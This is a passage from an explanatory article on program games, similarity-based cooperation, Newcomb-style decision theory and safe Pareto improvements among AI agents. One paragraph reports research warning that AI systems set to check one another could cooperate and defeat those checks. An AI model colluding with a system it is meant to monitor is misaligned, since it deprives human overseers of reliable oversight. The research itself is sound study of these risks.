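The algorithm never analyses source code, but it does need to run the other programs, which their owners may not allow. Oesterheld pointed out that trading firms, for example, have good reason to hide how their algorithms work, and he expects that agents usually won't see each other's full code. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) similarly argues that DiGiovanni and Clifton's approach may be impractical because it requires agents to reveal the source code of their models.

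Some alternatives don't need access to code. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them on six language models that all defected in one-shot dilemmas. Contracts and third-party mediators worked best.

The simulating program must also be able to choose the random numbers its opponent uses, which is a more unusual requirement. A company that only let others query its agent would not meet it. The agent would have to accept a random sequence from outside and behave in a simulation just as it would in the real interaction.

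The strongest results also need everyone to use the same public sequence. If the players choose slightly different values of ε, the programs still halt, but their play no longer matches a repeated game exactly. If the players choose different public sequences, they are in the same position as players without shared randomness. Cooper and colleagues suggest that each player could include a random string in their program, and the programs could combine these strings into a common seed that no player could bias alone. However, a finite seed implies a last time step, at which a program could detect that it was not in a simulation and safely defect. The researchers hope that long seeds would make this too hard to exploit, but leave the details for future work.

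Halting is the least worrying of these assumptions. The programs halt against each other with probability 1, and against other programs that meet fairly mild conditions. A real system could impose a time limit, though the theorems don't cover what happens when a program reaches it.

### Program games with language models

Language models can now write and interpret strategies, which makes experiments possible. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave twelve models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time, and today's models are much stronger. The models tested did worse on programs that randomise, which is directly relevant to Cooper's work because all of her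 programs do so.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had language model agents write programs for repeated games and revise them after seeing the opponent's previous code. The programs inspected each other's code most in the first round of submissions and much less afterwards, when the agents could adapt to past play instead. These experiments are therefore weak evidence about one-shot games, where simulation matters most.

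*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) uses strategies written in plain English instead of code. One player decides whether to split a sum or take it all, and a language model applies that player's strategy after reading the other's. Of nine strategies, the best was to share with exactly those who would share with you, and the two unconditional strategies came last. When both players use the winning strategy, sharing and taking are both consistent with its text, and the model chose sharing. Glass attributes this to the model acting as judge rather than to the strategy. Cooper and colleagues' programs don't need a judge, because their actions at step 0 determine the outcome.

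Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) cite Cooper's paper in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, but work mainly with proofs because programs that naively simulate each other can run forever. They studied programs with only partial information about each other and found that more information allowed more cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They see this as a possible danger because some safety methods rely on AI systems to check one another, and cooperation between the checker and the system it checks would undermine those methods.

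## Cooperation between similar agents, and safe Pareto improvements

Two agents may be able to cooperate without running each other's programs if each knows that the other decides in much the same way. Philosophers disagree about whether this similarity is a good reason to cooperate. Cooper and her colleagues show that even sceptics can often accept it, provided they take seriously that they may be simulations. Similarity helps less when the agents want different outcomes, and her co-authors developed safe Pareto improvements for such cases.

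### Newcomb's problem and the twins

The disagreement goes back to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent sees a transparent box containing 1,000 dollars and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. A powerful predictor has already guessed the agent's choice. It put a million dollars in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left the box empty otherwise.

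In evidential decision theory, the choice is evidence of whether the million dollars is in the box. Someone who takes one box can expect $1 million and someone who takes both can expect $1,000, so the theory recommends taking one. In causal decision theory, only what the choice causes matters. The million is already in the box or it isn't, and taking both yields $1,000 more either way, so this theory recommends taking both.

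A Prisoner's Dilemma between twins who think alike has the same structure. Suppose the payoffs are the ones used earlier, and the other twin makes the same choice with probability *r*. On evidential reasoning, the expected payoff is 3*r* for cooperating and *r* + 4(1 − *r*) for defecting, so cooperating is better if *r* is above 2/3. On causal reasoning, *r* doesn't matter, because defecting earns one point more than cooperating whatever the other twin does.

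An agent that reasons causally, though, would commit itself to taking one box if it could do so before the predictor examined it. Without that commitment, it later takes both boxes, a choice it would earlier have paid to prevent.

### An agent that may be a simulation

Cooper and colleagues start from a way out that several authors had already suggested. The predictor may work by simulating the agent, and the agent can't tell whether it is the simulation. Suppose it gives each possibility a probability of 1/2. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. If it is real, taking one box costs it 1,000 dollars. The expected gain from taking one box is

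½ × 1,000,000 − ½ × 1,000 = 499,500 dollars.

Any probability above 1 in 1,001 would be enough. The argument assumes that a simulated agent cares about what the real one receives. If the predictor doesn't use a simulation, Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent should perhaps still identify with the prediction, because the prediction will match whatever the agent does.

The right probability of being simulated is less obvious if the predictor makes mistakes. A predictor that is right 75 per cent of the time might toss a coin, fill the box at random on heads, and simulate the agent on tails. Cooper and colleagues use a rule called generalised thirding, which makes the agent's probability of being in a given position proportional to the expected number of copies in that position. The agent is then equally likely to be the real agent after heads, the real agent after tails, or the simulation.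 Since its probability of being simulated is 1/3, it still gains about 332,667 dollars in expectation by taking one box.

Twins are harder, because one person's behaviour can depend on the other's in complicated ways. In the paper's example, the police have caught Dorothea and her twin Theodora robbing a bank. Cooperating costs Dorothea 2 whatever Theodora does, and Theodora's cooperation is worth 3 to her. Theodora takes a drug that stops her forming memories and faces the choice twice. She counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability

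*F*(*p*) = 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³.

Theodora would behave in exactly this way if she ran three simulations of Dorothea each time, followed the majority with probability 5/6, and otherwise did the opposite. That makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea gives a probability of 6/7 to being simulated. A simulation can only swing the majority if the other two disagree, and this only helps if Theodora also cooperates on the other occasion. Dorothea's expected gain from cooperating is therefore

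6/7 × 3 × (4/3)*p*(1 − *p*)*F*(*p*) − 1/7 × 2.

A policy is stable if an agent that expects to follow it has no causal reason to deviate. A policy that mixes the two choices is stable only if this expression is zero, which happens when *p* is about 0.36 or 0.88. Cooperating 88 per cent of the time is also the best policy to choose in advance. It gives Dorothea about 2.19, compared with 2.08 if she always cooperates or always defects.

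So causal reasoning can support the best policy, but it also supports bad ones. Always defecting is stable, and so is cooperating 36 per cent of the time, which is Dorothea's worst policy and gives her about 1.68.

### How far the approach goes

Some kinds of dependence don't match any finite number of simulations. Cooper and colleagues therefore also developed a method that does without them, which they call "Generalised Generalised Thirding". They consider what happens to another party's policy *F* if the agent shifts its own policy π slightly towards an action *a*:

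*F*(π + ε(*a* − π)) ≈ *F*(π) + ερ(τ(*a*) − *F*(π)).

Here τ(*a*) is the policy the other party moves towards, and the weight ρ measures how fast it moves. The agent gives each position a probability proportional to ρ times the number of times it expects the position to occur.

In a second version of the twins' problem, Dorothea takes a drug that makes her choose at random a fifth of the time, and Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability √(0.8*p* + 0.1). Cooper and colleagues use a weight of 0.8 for Dorothea and 2 for each of Theodora's two awakenings. Dorothea then assigns a probability of 0.8/4.8, or 1/6, to being Dorothea. Cooperating loses her 2 if she is Dorothea and gains her 0.6 on average if she is in one of Theodora's awakenings. Her expected gain from cooperating is 5/6 × 0.6 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6, whatever *p* is, so she always cooperates, which is also the best policy to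 choose in advance.

The main theorem covers every problem of this kind in which the dependence is differentiable (roughly, has no jumps or kinks). In these problems, a policy is stable exactly when no small shift towards any action would raise the payoff expected in advance. The best policy is always stable, but the worst sometimes is too, as Dorothea's 36 per cent shows, so an agent would still need some further reason to choose between them.

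If the dependence can jump, no reasonable assignment of probabilities always works. Cooper and colleagues prove this with an example in which the predictor poisons a bottle of wine if there is any chance that the agent will drink it. Drinking safe wine is worth 1, leaving the wine is worth 0, and drinking poison is worth −100, so the best policy is never to drink. But an agent that expects never to drink knows that the wine is safe. If it is the real agent, it gains 1 by drinking. If it is instead the predictor, its choice makes no difference, because it expects the real agent not to drink. It therefore has a causal reason to drink.

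This needs a predictor that can tell a probability of zero from one in a billion, which seems unlikely in practice. A more relevant limit may be the assumption that the other parties randomise independently each time they act. Cooper and colleagues show that this assumption is necessary.

### Agents that know only how similar they are

Two commercial AI agents are more likely to be similar than identical. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, by Oesterheld, Conitzer and three co-authors (not including Cooper), covers this case. It avoids the dispute between the two decision theories by analysing the problem from the point of view of the people who choose the agents. Each person submits a policy, and each policy receives a single number measuring how different the two policies are.

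The simplest useful policy cooperates if that number is no higher than some threshold. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from earlier, let the number be the gap between the two players' thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, both policies always cooperate. Suppose one player lowers her threshold by a small amount δ. Her policy then defects with probability 2δ, because her threshold is lower and the gap is wider. The other policy defects with probability δ, because the gap is wider. She gains one point when she defects and loses three when the other player does, for a net change of 2δ − 3δ = −δ, so she does better to leave her threshold at 1.

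With the right measure of difference, players can sustain any outcome that gives both of them more than their minimax payoffs, which is essentially the same range as in a program game with full access to code. A second, more encouraging theorem covers symmetric games with additively separable payoffs. Under fairly natural conditions on the measure, any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on must give both players the same payoff, which excludes the unequal deals possible in program games.

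The researchers also tested whether neural networks could learn this in a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma, where full cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection gives −5. Networks that only learned to respond to each other generally ended up defecting in all 26 runs. In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random opponents. Of these runs, 26 reached partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77. The networks had cooperated almost fully after the first stage, then unlearned some of it. The method may also fail against opponents that are well trained but uncooperative, since the networks practised only against copies of themselves and random opponents.

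Kundu and colleagues have since found that signals of similarity can get language models to cooperate too. Their theory scores similarity from 0 to 1. At 0, the equilibria are the ordinary Nash equilibria. In their example games, a score above 1/2 or 2/3 is enough to make full cooperation the only equilibrium. To score 1, the agents would need the same underlying model, instructions and surrounding software. Cooper also worked with Oesterheld and others on a 2024 dataset of Newcomb-like questions for language models.

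### Safe Pareto improvements

Similarity is less useful in the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If two identical drivers both refuse to swerve, they will crash. They could agree in advance who swerves, but each may expect to win without an agreement.

Cooper does not appear to have published anything on safe Pareto improvements, which are meant for such cases. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Publications* page lists two papers on them, neither by her, but the list is selective and also omits her papers on other subjects. Her known links to safe Pareto improvements are the acknowledgement and the grant decisions described earlier.

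Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine two countries that both want a desert with oil under it. Each can demand the desert or yield it, with or without raising an army:

| | Demand, army | Yield, army | Demand, no army | Yield, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand, army** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Yield, army** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Demand, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
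| **Yield, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Raising an army is better whatever the other country does, so only the four outcomes in the top left are realistic. If both countries demand the desert, they fight a devastating war.

The countries leave the decision to expert commissions, and by default tell them to do the best they can. Suppose they instead tell both commissions to raise no army, and to treat a clash of demands without armies as if it were worth −3 to each side. The commissions now face the same numbers as in the top left of the table, with different labels, so they should make the same demands as before. But if both demand the desert, the countries really get 1 each instead of −3, and every other outcome is worth what it was.

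In general, let Π(*G*) be the outcome if the representatives play game *G*. Another game *G*′ is a safe Pareto improvement on *G* if every player is certain to get at least as much from Π(*G*′) as from Π(*G*). The proof for the desert assumes that representatives never choose strictly dominated actions and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. It doesn't require an estimate of how likely war is. If each commission would have demanded the desert a quarter of the time, which is the symmetric equilibrium, the new instructions raise each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1. If the commissions would never have clashed, the new instructions leave neither country worse off.

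A surrogate goal applies this idea to threats. The owner of an AI agent gives it an additional goal that matters little to anyone else, such as preserving a meaningless file, and makes the agent care about it slightly more than about its original goal. Someone who wants to extort the agent can now threaten the file. The agent has to be as likely to give in to this threat as to an ordinary one, or the extortionist will go back to threatening what the owner values. If the agent refuses and the extortionist carries out the threat, only the file is lost. The instructions in the desert example resemble a pair of surrogate goals, one on each side.

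### Making the promises credible

Each country must make its new instruction conditional on the other's and be able to check that the other country's commission is bound by it. Otherwise one could send an army against an unarmed neighbour and get a payoff of 5. It may be hard to verify what an AI agent wants, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld looked for promises that are easier to check. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) is about commitments that others can verify after the game by looking at what the players did.

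One of their methods is a "token game". The players write down symbolic moves and reveal them simultaneously, having already committed to act in the real game according to the result. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give an example based on Chicken, in which player 2 can also concede. Conceding gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing, so player 2 would normally never do it. With side payments, it becomes useful:

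| Symbolic moves | Payoffs in ordinary Chicken | Payoffs in the token game | What the players actually do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Crash with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| Only player 1 dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 2 concedes and receives 3 |
| Only player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 2 concedes and receives 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 2 concedes and receives 4 |

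Every payoff moves halfway towards 5, so the players' incentives keep the same structure. The players have to keep some risk of a crash because, without it, daring would be safer than before and they might dare more often.

In some games, the players cannot gain from side payments alone. They can then sell a security to an outsider, who receives the surplus if the symbolic moves are bad. In a symmetric version of Chicken, the security pays 24 if both dare and nothing otherwise. A buyer who thinks each player dares with probability 1/6 should pay up to 2/3 for it, and the players keep the money whatever happens. The buyer can lose money, so the arrangement is safe only for the players.

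### Cheating and choosing

People may demand more if conflict would do less harm, much as insurance can make them careless. In its research agenda on the subject, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) treats this as a main reason an agent might refuse an improvement that would benefit everyone. To guard against this, an agent could insist that the other side make the same demands it would have made if the agent had refused to take part. This may not be strict enough. Someone might demand 60 per cent from everybody because most people now use safe Pareto improvements, but would have demanded only 50 per cent from a counterpart they knew did not. CLR's researchers haven't settled whether agents need to rule that out as well.

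Three of them, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, give a partial answer in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, which studies programs that renegotiate after a failed bargain. Suppose one AI demands half of some prize, and another demands 80 per cent and threatens to set off a doomsday device. Their programs still make these demands, but if both programs can renegotiate, they replace the device with a less destructive fight. The paper gives conditions under which each agent would choose such a program for selfish reasons. Agents must be able to verify how the others' programs would have responded to different programs, and must not expect those who opt out to punish those who take part. CLR now wants to relax or better understand both conditions.

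The parties may also have to bargain over which improvement to adopt if they disagree about it. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, agents can still coordinate well enough that none does worse than if it had fully conceded to the others' demands. That minimum is much better than catastrophe but may be far from a good deal.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld found a related trade-off in experiments with 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Adding payments to token games made improvements much more common and larger than earlier methods did. But payments tended to make it harder to choose between improvements, because they let players shift gains from one to the other. Changing the representatives' goals, as in the desert example, tended to cause less disagreement.

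Oesterheld has raised the more basic objection that, although a safe Pareto improvement beats the default instructions, this does not show that the players should choose it over every other instruction they could give. DiGiovanni and colleagues try to avoid the problem by constructing improvements on any programs the agents might have used, without treating any of them as the default.

CLR expects advanced AI systems to use these methods by default, but worries that a hasty commitment could make them impossible. For example, a developer might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed the humans, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. CLR plans to test current models for such commitments and reasoning errors, and to persuade AI companies to keep the option open where that is easy. Its researchers have found that models mostly reason poorly about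 the subject, but they are preparing to delegate more of the work to models as they improve. One question they hope to delegate is how an AI's views on decision theory affect its willingness to use safe Pareto improvements. They cite "Cooper et al.", presumably Emery Cooper and her co-authors, for the claim that such views are not self-correcting, so the attitudes of early systems could persist in later ones.
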